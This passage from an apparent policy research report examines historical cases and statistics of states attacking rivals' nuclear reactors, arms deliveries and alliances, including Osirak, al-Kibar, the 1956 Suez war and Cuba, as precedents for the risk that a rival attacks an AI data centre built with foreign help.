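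The technicians came back early in 1981 and resumed work toward starting the reactor. On 7 June, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

By then, the United States and Israel assessed that the reactor could start as soon as the remaining fuel arrived and technicians installed it. Israeli generals had warned Begin that bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive fallout, so Israel would lose its chance to attack once the reactor started. Lewis found this argument credible, provided one accepted Begin's premise that an Iraqi bomb within one to three years was an unacceptable risk. He also mentioned other motives, including the Israeli election three weeks away and a wish to intimidate Syria, which had moved missiles into Lebanon. The date on which the reactor would have started remains in dispute.

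The timing of the air raid fits Bas and Coe's model better than Benson and Smith's, because in Bas and Coe's model the rival waits until a programme is nearly ready. Israel had known about the sale for more than five years when it bombed the reactor. But it probably began using violence two years earlier, while the reactor was still in France. Covert sabotage took few resources and could be denied, so Israel had less reason to save it for the last moment.

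### What the raid cost Israel

The UN Security Council condemned the attack within two weeks. The United States suspended deliveries of F-16s, because Israel had agreed to use American aircraft only in legitimate self-defence. The anger did not last, and deliveries resumed within months. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* recounts that, a week after the raid, Reagan's national security adviser told him he did not have to rule on whether Israel had broken American law. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed condemning Israel harshly without punishing it. In 1982 the American delegation walked out of the IAEA's general conference after a vote to reject Israel's credentials, and the United States stayed away from the agency until the following February.

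France did not retaliate, although the raid killed a French citizen and France lost a contract. François Mitterrand, who had become president in May 1981, was friendlier to Israel than his predecessors and stricter about nuclear exports. His government decided to supply only Caramel fuel to any rebuilt reactor, and eventually declined to rebuild it at all, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. Reiter also reports a claim from Hamza's memoir that France knew of the raid in advance and may have helped. The claim is based on a guidance transmitter in the wreckage and a meeting that drew French staff away from the site that day, but it deserves little weight given its source.

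### Did destroying Osirak delay an Iraqi bomb?

Many politicians have thought that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor clearly worked. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said it delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years, and Bill Clinton called it "a really good thing" in retrospect. They give Israel some of the credit for the fact that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991.

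Jeremy Tamsett made the most careful case for this view. He argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to give up on plutonium and enrich uranium instead, and that Iraq never solved the supply, scientific and engineering problems this involved. Reiter replies that the plutonium route was already close to a dead end. Tamsett's figure of 25 kilograms of plutonium a year is three times even the Israeli estimate, and cheating on any scale would probably have led France to cut off the fuel. Iraq would also have lacked a working bomb in 1991 with or without the raid, because it had not solved the design problems. If Reiter is right, Iraq's failure to get a bomb by 1991 is almost no evidence of the raid's effect.

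Iraq's response to the attack is the stronger evidence. In September 1981 Saddam brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while it continued to receive foreign help that nobody inspected, including centrifuge technology bought from West Germany.

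By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and about three a year from 1997. The war over Kuwait stopped the enrichment program, and Saddam had started that war for reasons unrelated to Osirak.

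In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer takes a position between the two camps, though closer to Reiter's. Using new Iraqi sources, she argues that the attack set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability. She and Reiter disagree about the period before 1981. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but his source for the order is again Hamza. Without Hamza's testimony, her account that the raid turned an aimless programme into a determined one seems more likely.

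Ten weeks after the raid on Osirak, State Department intelligence analysts judged that it had temporarily set Iraq back by limiting access to material and foreign help, but that it might have increased Iraq's interest in getting the bomb. Arms Control Wonk (2005) quotes the later American investigation of Iraq's weapons, which found that losing the reactor and failing to replace it pushed Iraq towards secret enrichment. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the term "preventive war paradox" for an attack that succeeds militarily but makes the attacker less secure in the long run. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* uses Osirak as a prime example.

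To assess whether strikes work in general, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2011) compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. The peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime raids were less effective because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The strikes that worked came well before the target was close to having a weapon, which is also when strikes are hardest to justify under international law.

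Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that early strikes might work better because a state that has barely started its programme may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may struggle to find another supplier. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. Strikes on programmes between these two stages have mixed results. This hypothesis rests on very few cases, and Iraq in 1981 fits it awkwardly because the programme was young, yet the attack made Saddam spend far more on it.

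Israel's leaders could act on their view without winning this argument. Begin treated the raid as a precedent, and Israel has since followed the "Begin Doctrine", a commitment to stop regional enemies from getting nuclear weapons.

### Syria's hidden reactor

Israel next applied the doctrine in eastern Syria, where North Korea was helping Syria build a reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. Syria had not declared the reactor, so inspectors had not visited it. When Israel attacked, the reactor had not yet run, and Fuhrmann judges that Syria was nowhere near building a weapon.

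By 2007 Israel knew enough about the site to want it destroyed, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the mission would have been militarily straightforward. He declined because he thought bombing a sovereign country without warning or announced justification would bring "severe blowback". Israel's air force bombed the site alone that September.

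Israel faced little blowback. Few leaders condemned the attack, and Syria could hardly demand sympathy because it would not admit to having the building. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more.

Israel bombed both Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was declared and under inspection, and Syria's secret reactor just before they could start operating. International inspection made the outcry afterwards much greater but apparently did not affect the decision to attack. This is discouraging for a supplier that hopes to protect an ally's new technology by opening it to inspection, although two decisions by one country are thin evidence.

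### Iran's power station at Bushehr

West German companies began building a civilian nuclear power station for Iran at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, in the 1970s. When Iraq first bombed it, on 24 March 1984, it was unfinished and a long way from any military use.

Iraqi aircraft attacked Bushehr several more times over the next few years, despite an IAEA resolution against attacks on nuclear installations, and a raid in 1987 killed a West German nuclear official. Iraq knew from its own experience how a civilian reactor could serve a weapons programme. But Fuhrmann describes the raids as part of a wider campaign against Iranian economic and industrial targets. Iraq would probably have bombed a large, expensive power station even if it had not been nuclear, so Bushehr is a weak example of preventive attack.

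The bombing helped to drive out West Germany, which did not return to finish the plant. Iran found another supplier in Russia, which took over in 1995, and the plant began supplying electricity in 2011.

### Attacks that governments planned and did not make

France secretly supplied Israel's own reactor at Dimona, starting in the late 1950s. During the crisis of May 1967, Egypt had plans to destroy it. Fuhrmann notes that Soviet help was possible. The United States and the Soviet Union had both urged President Nasser not to attack first, and he held back. On 5 June Israel attacked first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. An Egyptian raid would have come late anyway, since the reactor had already been running for several years.

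Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta is a borderline case of foreign help. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken centrifuge designs from his job in the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies, so India had no single foreign government to press. Indira Gandhi considered attacking Kahuta jointly with Israel in 1982 and 1984, and her son Rajiv considered it again in 1986–87. Fuhrmann cites an account in which Indira Gandhi approved a strike and cancelled it at the last minute. One reason was fear of international condemnation. India also risked retaliation. Pakistani officials considered hitting Indian nuclear installations during the 1984 crisis, and Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid might well have led to war.

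When the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme, the target was a great-power competitor, unlike in the other cases. Soviet advisers had helped start the programme before Moscow withdrew them in 1960. In the early 1960s American officials expected a Chinese test soon, and President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop it. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest. Fuhrmann attributes American restraint partly to the expected military costs. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Five years later, during a border conflict with China, the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking the nuclear facilities it had helped China start building.

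INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli assessment of such decisions, lists considerations that weigh against a strike, including sanctions, escalation to all-out war (above all if the two countries share a border) and the chance that the problem will go away because the hostile regime falls or the great powers step in. The United States stepped in over North Korea's reactors in 1994. It was ready to risk war, but a diplomatic deal stopped the crisis for several years.

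### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Foreign help mattered much less by the time Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran got its early centrifuges from Khan's network but had long since learned to build its own, and there was no incoming shipment for an attack to intercept. The program also didn't depend on a single building. In 2012, Fuhrmann had already named six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy.

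In June 2025, the attackers did not bomb Bushehr, the one large plant that still depended on a foreign supplier. The reactor was full of fuel, so bombing it could have contaminated the Gulf. Russian staff also worked there, and President Putin said Israel had agreed to ensure their safety.

These preventive strikes are weak evidence about transfers, but they show that being nearly able to build a bomb is poor protection. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew from 2023 to 2025. When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the nuclear programme was one of several targets. RUSI's *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* (2026) describes an attempt to destroy the programme and Iran's missiles from the air while weakening the regime's ability to repress its people. Ifri (2026), a French research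 institute, judges that the campaign failed to achieve regime change, its central political objective, before the ceasefire of 8 April.

### What the attacked plants had in common

The nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria each depended mostly on one building, Osirak in Iraq and al-Kibar in Syria. Destroying these buildings looked worthwhile because neither country had a second one. Iraq, North Korea and Iran learned to spread out and hide their facilities, so the easiest targets became rarer after 1981.

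Whether the damage lasted depended largely on the supplier. Osirak was never rebuilt because France would not do it. Russia was willing to finish the plant that West Germany had left incomplete at Bushehr, which is why that plant exists today. If a data hall in Abu Dhabi were bombed, American companies could replace it as long as they and the Emirati government still wanted one there, and this makes bombing it less tempting.

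The reactors also took years to build, in plain view in Iraq's case, and became much harder to attack once they started up, because bombing them could then spread fallout. Israel therefore had a deadline. A rival has less reason to rush to attack a data centre, which can open one building at a time, as the Abu Dhabi campus is doing, and is no more dangerous to the surrounding area if bombed after it starts operating than before.

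Every attacker already had a violent history with its target. Israel and Iraq had fought in 1948 and 1973, and Israel and Iran had been exchanging fire since 2024 when Israel and the United States struck Iran. By contrast, Israel did not attack Algeria, which built a reactor with Chinese help, may have wanted nuclear weapons and had poor relations with Israel. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the absence of a major war between the two countries.

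No supplier fought to defend the plant it had helped build. France complained, North Korea had helped in secret and could hardly protest, and West Germany had already stopped work. None had combat forces stationed beside the site, whereas the United States has them beside the campus in Abu Dhabi. American troops make an attack riskier, but they also make the campus part of a base that Iran has other reasons to attack. None of the nuclear cases is similar enough to show which effect would be larger.

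These features don't fully explain the attacks, because Kahuta had nearly all of them and India did not attack it. It was Pakistan's critical plant, it took years to complete, no foreign troops guarded it, and India and Pakistan had fought three wars. But Pakistan could have bombed Indian reactors in return, while Iraq in 1981 was less able to retaliate because it had no border with Israel and was fighting an exhausting war with Iran. Iran's choices changed once it was at war. In 1977, when Iran and Iraq were at peace, Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites, and Iran was not interested. In 1980, Iran bombed Osirak eight days after Iraq invaded.

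## Case histories: arms deals, missile deliveries and new alliances

Enemies of Iraq and Syria feared that the two countries' reactors would be used to make one kind of weapon, the nuclear bomb. Shared AI would probably strengthen a recipient in a way more like a large arms purchase, improving many military tasks at once, but only after people have learned to use it. Arms deals and new alliances are therefore closer precedents, although the motives for the attacks in those cases are harder to determine.

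### The Czech arms deal and Israel's war of 1956

On 27 September 1955 President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that Egypt was buying weapons from Czechoslovakia, with Soviet approval. Israel, Egypt's regional enemy, invaded thirteen months later.

The historian Guy Laron (2007), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, reconstructs the deal from Czech and Soviet documents. That summer, Egypt asked a Czech negotiator for weapons including 80 MiG fighters, 20 bombers and 150 tanks. Nasser told the Soviet ambassador that he feared Israeli attacks. An Israeli raid on Gaza had killed 34 Egyptian soldiers in February. Nasser also feared that Britain and the United States were isolating him through the Baghdad Pact, their new regional alliance. Laron concludes that Nasser wanted the weapons to defend against Israel, and notes that Nasser agreed in late September to begin peace negotiations.

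Israel's leaders had no reason to rely on that. In October, American intelligence agencies warned in the U.S. Department of State's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* that the deal had "substantially increased the risk" of an Israeli preventive war, possibly within months. They thought Egypt would need at least a year after delivery to use most of the equipment effectively, so Israel had a long time in which to attack first. They also thought an unmistakable American commitment to stop any aggressor by force, which Washington did not give, would almost certainly prevent a war.

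Israel's first response, though, was to call off an attack. Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and that autumn Israel planned to seize the straits, knowing this might lead to war. According to *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7* (Golani, 2010), news of the Czech deal stopped the operation. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's defence minister and soon its prime minister again, ruled out anything that could turn into a war until Israel had found weapons of its own. He also told his chief of staff, Moshe Dayan, to prepare for war the following summer. In November the American embassy reported that many in Israel saw buying arms as the alternative to preventive war (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*). The army had just passed up a good pretext for attacking the Egyptian divisions in Sinai.

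France agreed in June 1956 to supply the arms because it believed Nasser was helping the rebels in Algeria. The first shipment arrived on 24 July. Two days later Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company, and Britain and France began looking for an excuse to invade Egypt. At a secret meeting in Sèvres, Britain, France and Israel agreed that Israel would attack towards the canal and that the other two would then step in, posing as peacemakers. Israel attacked on 29 October.

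Dayan had pressed for a preventive war ever since the Czech arms deal was announced, according to Shlaim (1997), in *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956*. The historian Mordechai Bar-On, who had run Dayan's office, also says the path to war began with the deal, according to a review in Middle East Quarterly. Ben-Gurion gave a similar account to parliament in March 1957, in a speech reproduced in the Center for Online Judaic Studies' *The Suez Canal War*. He cited the deal and Israel's failure to match it, but also a new military pact between Egypt, Jordan and Syria that he said had put Israel in immediate danger. The claim of immediate danger describes a pre-emptive war rather than a preventive one, but there is reason to discount it, because he was defending the invasion as lawful self-defence at the time.

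Laron has since challenged the conventional story in two papers. *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win* (Laron 2009) shows that Egypt had serious trouble absorbing the weapons and that Israeli intelligence still considered Egypt's army no match for Israel's. This is strong evidence against the idea that Israel expected an imminent Egyptian attack, but much weaker evidence against the preventive explanation, since a state fighting a preventive war wants to fight while it is still ahead. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (Laron 2015) presents a challenge that is harder to answer. It argues that an economic crisis caused by mass immigration brought together a "war coalition" of Ben-Gurion, party bosses and the army, each with its own reasons for war. Israel could have responded to the same threat by strengthening its defences.

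Ben-Gurion's aims at Sèvres also went well beyond countering Egypt's new aircraft. Shlaim writes that he proposed dividing Jordan, moving Israel's border north into Lebanon and taking control of the Straits of Tiran.

The plan to seize the straits suggests that Israel might have gone to war even without the Czech deal. But the deal sent Israel to France for weapons, and France brought it into the 1956 war. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, treats that war as a case in which the preventive motive mattered but other conditions were also necessary. He adds that he can't think of any war for which a preventive motive was enough by itself. His reading of 1956 seems the fairest. It also means that a rival's first reaction is a poor guide to the danger. Anyone who judged the Czech deal by the six months after its announcement would have concluded that it had made Israel more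 cautious.

### German rocket scientists in Egypt

Egypt's next big acquisition was mainly people. Three German rocket experts moved there in late 1961 and recruited about 35 scientists and technicians, according to The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*. A fourth, Heinz Krug, stayed in Munich and ran the company that bought their supplies. The West German government had not sent them, so Israel had no supplier state to bargain with or threaten.

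Nasser boasted in July 1962 of new rockets that could reach all of Israel, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Nazi Fugitives Hired by Israel*. Krug vanished in September. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* says that a former SS officer working with Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, killed him, and that Yitzhak Shamir, later prime minister, led the team. The Los Angeles Times' *Shamir Ran Mossad Hit Squad, Paper Says* summarises a Haaretz report that also describes Shamir's role. In November, one parcel bomb maimed a German secretary and another killed five Egyptians. Early in 1963, Swiss police arrested two men who had threatened a scientist's daughter on Israel's behalf.

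There was some logic in targeting the West German technicians. American analysts expected Egypt to deploy a few missiles by mid-1964 only if the technicians stayed and foreign parts kept coming, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. Removing a few dozen people before they had trained Egyptian replacements could have stopped the programme.

But an American estimate from December 1963, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Intelligence Estimate on the UAR Missile Program* (1963), called the military value of Egypt's missiles "trifling". Each would carry no more than 500 pounds and might miss by miles, and none would have a nuclear warhead. An American official complained to Israeli officers that Israeli intelligence was exaggerating the Egyptian threat to its own government, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Summary of U.S.-Israel Talks on UAR Military Capability*.

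One explanation is that Israel's leaders sincerely misjudged the threat. Less than twenty years after the Holocaust, German scientists were building weapons for a government that wanted Israel gone. In *Nasser's 'Nazi Rockets'*, Howard describes the panic in Israel in the spring of 1963, when newspapers and radio reported death rays and a radioactive cobalt warhead. Another explanation is that the intelligence service was pursuing a policy of its own. Jewish Virtual Library's *Memorandum on Israeli and UAR Nuclear Capabilities*, written in the White House in March 1963, suggests that Israel publicised the German help partly to justify what its agents were doing in Europe. JTA's *Chief of Israel's Security Services Resigns* reported at the time that Ben-Gurion had rejected his security chief's reading of the affair and that the chief had resigned.

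Both explanations are probably partly true. Israel's violence was meant to be preventive and began within weeks of Nasser's boast, but the shift in power it responded to was mostly imaginary. Egypt and its suppliers could not have avoided the violence by keeping the programme militarily insignificant.

West Germany eventually drew many of the scientists home by offering them work. Their rockets were also performing badly, so nobody can say how much the bombs and threats contributed to their leaving. The parallel in AI is joint development, where engineers bring the know-how with them, so missile defences around a data centre would not protect an engineer living in another country.

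### Russian missiles for Cyprus

In January 1997 the Greek Cypriot government agreed to buy S-300 anti-aircraft missiles from Russia for about $450 million. Turkey had occupied the north of Cyprus since 1974 and controlled the sky above the island. Within days, The Independent reported, Turkey's defence minister threatened a blockade and even a military strike. The Cypriot president, Glafcos Clerides, rejected an American proposal to suspend military flights instead. That November Turkish forces practised destroying the missiles, according to the timeline in Karsera (1998).

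The S-300 is a defensive weapon, but this did not reassure Turkey, because the missiles would have ended Turkish air superiority over Cyprus and with it much of Turkey's ability to coerce the Greek Cypriots. Turkey also complained that the missiles could reach aircraft in its own airspace.

Delivery was due about two years after the order, roughly the time it takes to build a data centre in the Gulf. Turkey made its threats at once but tied them to the missiles' arrival. As the date approached, *Defusing the Missile Crisis in the Aegean* (Phillips and Anderson, 1998) warned that a war between Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, was becoming more likely. In December 1998 Clerides agreed to let Greece put the missiles on Crete instead.

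No one knows whether Turkey would have attacked. Loizides notes in *Greece on S-300 missile deployment in Cyprus* that Turkey's leaders faced an election in April 1999 and were reluctant to back down, which could have pushed them into a strike or only into louder threats. The threats also may not have been what changed Clerides's mind. The Los Angeles Times (1999) says he had ordered the missiles to strengthen his position in negotiations with Turkey. If so, he could give them up more easily than if he had thought them essential. Chatham House's *Cyprus* (1998) connects the military build-up to the island's talks on joining the European Union, which gave Cyprus a great deal to lose from a war.

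Turkey also objected to putting the missiles on Crete. Western diplomats feared that the missiles' radar might lock on to a Turkish aircraft and that its pilot would fire back, but this did not happen. Tensions had already eased somewhat after the announcement, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Greece did not test-fire the system until 2013 (Anastasiou, *S-300s tested in Greece*).

The move worked because it removed most of what Turkey objected to. Crete is more than 500 kilometres west of Cyprus, too far away for the missiles to protect it. Moving a data centre would do less to remove a rival's objection. If the UAE rented the same computing power in Europe, the machines would be out of Iran's easy reach, but the UAE's armed forces could still use most of that power over a cable, so Iran's underlying complaint would remain.

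### Soviet missiles in Cuba

When the Soviet Union sent nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, Soviet crews operated them and Moscow kept command of the warheads. In that respect the deployment resembled an American company running its own data centre on an ally's soil.

An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb them and then invade. Kennedy instead announced a naval blockade on 22 October, which kept the longest-range missiles from arriving but did not remove those already on the island. The blockade was a use of force short of an attack, and it left both sides time to bargain.

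Soviet control of the missiles in Cuba did not reassure Kennedy, because he feared the Soviet Union, his great-power rival, more than he feared that Cuba would fire them. Supplier control reassures a rival only if the rival trusts the supplier more than the recipient. American control of the machines might reassure a state that feared reckless Emirati generals, but it gives Iran little reason to feel safer, since the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026.

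But supplier control made the crisis easier to end. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed without consulting Fidel Castro to withdraw the missiles, and Castro was furious. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union had not attacked the missiles in Turkey, which were close to its border and had warheads under American control.

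Historians still argue about how far Kennedy acted to prevent a shift in power. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him on the first day of discussions that the missiles did not change the strategic balance, because the United States had far more warheads. The military chiefs disagreed. Kennedy had tolerated Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba that summer, but in September he had warned that he would not accept offensive ones. Congressional elections were also due in early November. He later said that the missiles would have changed the balance politically, because appearances matter. That is a kind of preventive motive, though it concerns how strong each side seemed rather than who would win a war.

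### Alliances that rivals attacked and alliances they accepted

An alliance can shift power more than any arms deal, but a rival often has no target to bomb while the alliance is forming. Benson and Smith tested their model of a supplier, a recipient and a rival against several examples. The length of the rival's advance warning does not by itself distinguish the violent cases from the peaceful ones.

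| Alliance | Time the rival had | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet–Chinese treaty, February 1950 | Months | The United States did not attack |
| US–Taiwan treaty, December 1954 | Months | China shelled Quemoy |
| United Germany in NATO, October 1990 | Less than a year | The Soviet Union consented |
| Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in NATO, March 1999 | Nearly a decade | Russia protested |
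| NATO membership promised to Georgia, April 2008 | No date set | Russia invaded in August 2008 |

In 1954 the Chinese Communists wanted to stop the United States from allying with the Nationalist government they had driven to Taiwan. In a July telegram quoted by Benson and Smith, their Central Committee made it the party's central task to "break up" the planned treaty. In September they began shelling Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island just off the mainland.

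The telegram is unusually good evidence of China's motive. It does not rule out other motives, since the Nationalists used the offshore islands for raids and Beijing wanted the islands anyway. China also chose a mild form of attack, shelling an outpost instead of invading Taiwan. The shelling failed to prevent the treaty, which Washington signed in December. But the treaty did not explicitly commit the United States to defend Quemoy, so the shelling may have made the Americans more careful about what they promised.

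The United States had faced a similar choice in 1949, when it learned that the Soviet Union would probably sign a treaty with the new Communist government in China. President Truman decided against military action. His restraint is weak evidence that concessions or careful timing keep the peace, because only a huge war could have stopped the treaty, and even that might have pushed the two governments closer together.

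German unification is a better test because the Soviet Union could easily have obstructed it. About 400,000 Soviet troops were stationed in East Germany, and refusing to withdraw them might have been enough. In February 1990 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said he could not accept a united Germany in NATO. Benson and Smith attribute his change of mind to the terms he was offered. Germany agreed to limit its armed forces to 370,000 and lend the Soviet Union large sums. NATO accepted limits on troops and nuclear weapons in the former East Germany, and Soviet forces got more time to leave.

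Gorbachev's memoirs support this account that the limits were important in making a settlement possible. Still, he had resisted his generals' calls for action throughout, and using force would have wrecked his relations with the West while the Soviet economy was failing. The concessions may have persuaded a leader who already had strong reasons not to fight, but they probably would not have satisfied Stalin.

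Russia's failure to resist NATO's enlargement in 1999 has at least two explanations as well. First, the allies took years over it, and in 1997 they told Russia that they had no plans to put nuclear weapons in the new member states. Second, Russia was weak. Its army had just lost a war in Chechnya, a small region of its own country, and could hardly have attacked Poland. If a weak rival does not react, a supplier should not assume that the rival has accepted the change.

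By 2008 Russia had recovered. In April NATO promised that Georgia would one day become a member but did not say when. Benson and Smith argue that this sped up Georgia's path to membership and provoked the war in August. In 2011 President Dmitry Medvedev told Russian troops that without the war, Georgia would already have joined NATO. But the fighting escalated when Georgia attacked the separatist capital of South Ossetia, and NATO had just declined to give Georgia a formal plan for membership. If the promise helped cause the war, it may have done so by alarming Russia without protecting Georgia in the meantime.

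Allies have sometimes avoided this danger by cooperating in secret. France and Russia secretly negotiated their alliance against Germany for almost three years before it took effect in 1894. The United States and the UAE could share access to a model secretly, but they could not hide a 5-gigawatt campus.

### Why these cases can't give a frequency

Documents from inside a government can show what its leaders feared and in what order they acted. Without the evidence about the Straits of Tiran, the Czech deal would look like a simple push towards war. But historians tend to write about arms deals that led to a crisis, and most of the thousands of deliveries of aircraft and missiles to allies since 1945 did not. Benson and Smith also chose their alliances by hand, so their work doesn't correct this selection bias.

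Benson and Smith also looked through the wars fought between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence that states had started any of them to stop an alliance from forming. Their search is better evidence of how often this happens than any single case, but it would miss threats, sabotage and limited attacks such as the shelling of Quemoy.

Larger datasets have a different weakness. Levy points out that the usual statistical measures of national power count things like soldiers and industrial output, which change gradually. The Czech arms deal did not show up in these measures, even though analysts in Washington saw within weeks that it had made war more likely.

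## Statistics and survey experiments: how often transfers lead to attacks

The usual measures of national power did not reflect the Czech arms deal, but researchers can avoid that problem by counting attacks directly. This is easiest for nuclear programmes, because few countries have had one and an air raid on a reactor is hard to hide.

### Which nuclear programmes other states attacked

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They compared pairs of states, each with a possible attacker and a possible target. Attacks or plans to attack were more likely when the two states had a history of violence between them, when the target had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states' foreign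 policy interests were far apart.

The coefficient for past violence is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If the model is a logit, the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome, a violent history multiplies the odds of an attack or a serious plan by about 17. This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 120. The baseline odds are also tiny. If a pair without a violent history had a 1 in 10,000 chance in a given year, a pair with one would have a chance of about 17 in 10,000.

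In 2020 Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. This makes a computational error unlikely, but it does not show that the result would hold with a different model or list of cases.

The list matters a lot because it contains so few targets. In Fuhrmann's cases, attackers hit the nuclear programmes of only three countries without the bomb before 2000: Germany (at a plant in occupied Norway), Iraq and Iran. Iran, Israel, the United States and Britain all bombed Iraq, so any finding about autocracies partly reflects attacks on Saddam Hussein's government. Syria, also an autocracy, became the fourth target in 2007. But if half of all possible targets had been autocracies, there would be a one-in-sixteen chance that all four countries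 attacked were autocracies. Governments have also planned attacks on the nuclear programmes of democracies, including Israel and India.

Fuhrmann argues that this is because outsiders find autocrats harder to read and expect fewer institutions to restrain them. Brent Scowcroft, the American national security adviser during the 1991 Gulf War, thought Saddam's "notoriously mercurial" behaviour made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous.

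If the pattern carries over from reactors to data centres, which is a large assumption, Iran and the UAE are a high-risk pair. Iran attacked the UAE in 2026, the two governments take opposite sides over the United States, and the UAE is a monarchy. China and Japan also have a violent past and opposed interests, but Japan is a democracy, which would make that pair less risky.

### Whether fear of retaliation holds attackers back

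Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and that concern about international condemnation did not appear to affect their willingness to strike. States accepted serious consequences when they found the other side's bomb threatening enough. This fits Benson and Smith's alliance model, in which making war more damaging hardly changes the rival's decision.

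The case histories are less clear, since fear of condemnation or retaliation helped to restrain India over Kahuta and President Bush over Syria.

One reason for the difference may be that the study groups attacks with serious plans to attack. India in 1984 counts as a positive case even though it held back, so an analysis of the combined cases can't show what stopped it. The study also has few cases. If its estimate for retaliation was about as imprecise as the one for past violence, fear of retaliation would have had to cut the odds of an attack about sevenfold to be statistically significant. The study would probably have missed an effect that halved the odds.

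The result is good evidence that threats of retaliation are unreliable, but it does little to show that they are useless. An American promise to punish an attack on a data centre in the Gulf might therefore not be enough to deter Iran if it thought the data centre itself was a grave danger.

### A base rate from nuclear transfers

None of this shows how often a transfer leads to an attack. Measuring that requires starting with a list of transfers, including those that were not followed by one.

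*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) lists the countries that received "sensitive nuclear assistance" between 1945 and 2000. The term covers help designing or building a bomb, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

Rivals had reason to worry about such help. Kroenig estimates that it multiplied a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by about eight, and by more than four among states that already had a weapons programme. Rivals may still have overestimated how much a bomb would help its owner. Fuhrmann cites an analysis of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, in which nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded.

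There are twelve recipients on Kroenig's list. The table sets beside each one what its enemies did, based mainly on Fuhrmann's survey of cases.

| Recipient | Supplier and first year of help | What other states did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Soviet Union, 1958 | United States considered a strike, early 1960s | Considered |
| Israel | France, 1959 | Egypt planned a raid, 1967 | Considered |
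| Japan | France, 1971 | | Neither |
| Pakistan | France and later China, 1974 | India considered a strike, 1982–87 | Considered |
| Taiwan | France, 1975 | | Neither |
| Iraq | Italy, 1976 | Iran bombed it in 1980, Israel in 1981 | Attacked |
| Brazil | West Germany, 1979 | | Neither |
| Egypt | France, 1980 | | Neither |
| Iran | China and Pakistan, from 1984 | Iraq bombed it from 1984, Israel and the United States in 2025 | Attacked |
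| Algeria | China, 1986 | | Neither |
| Libya | Pakistan, 1997 | | Neither |
| North Korea | Pakistan, 1997 | United States considered a strike, 1994 | Considered |

Other states attacked 2 of the 12 recipients (17%) and attacked or seriously considered attacking 6 (50%). The table leaves out Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Israel's reactor because Israel had acquired nuclear weapons more than twenty years earlier, so the attack could not have been preventive.

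These fractions overstate the evidence that transfers provoke attacks. The American plans against North Korea came three years before Pakistan's help, so they can't have been a response to it. Without North Korea, the second figure falls to 5 of 12, or 42%.

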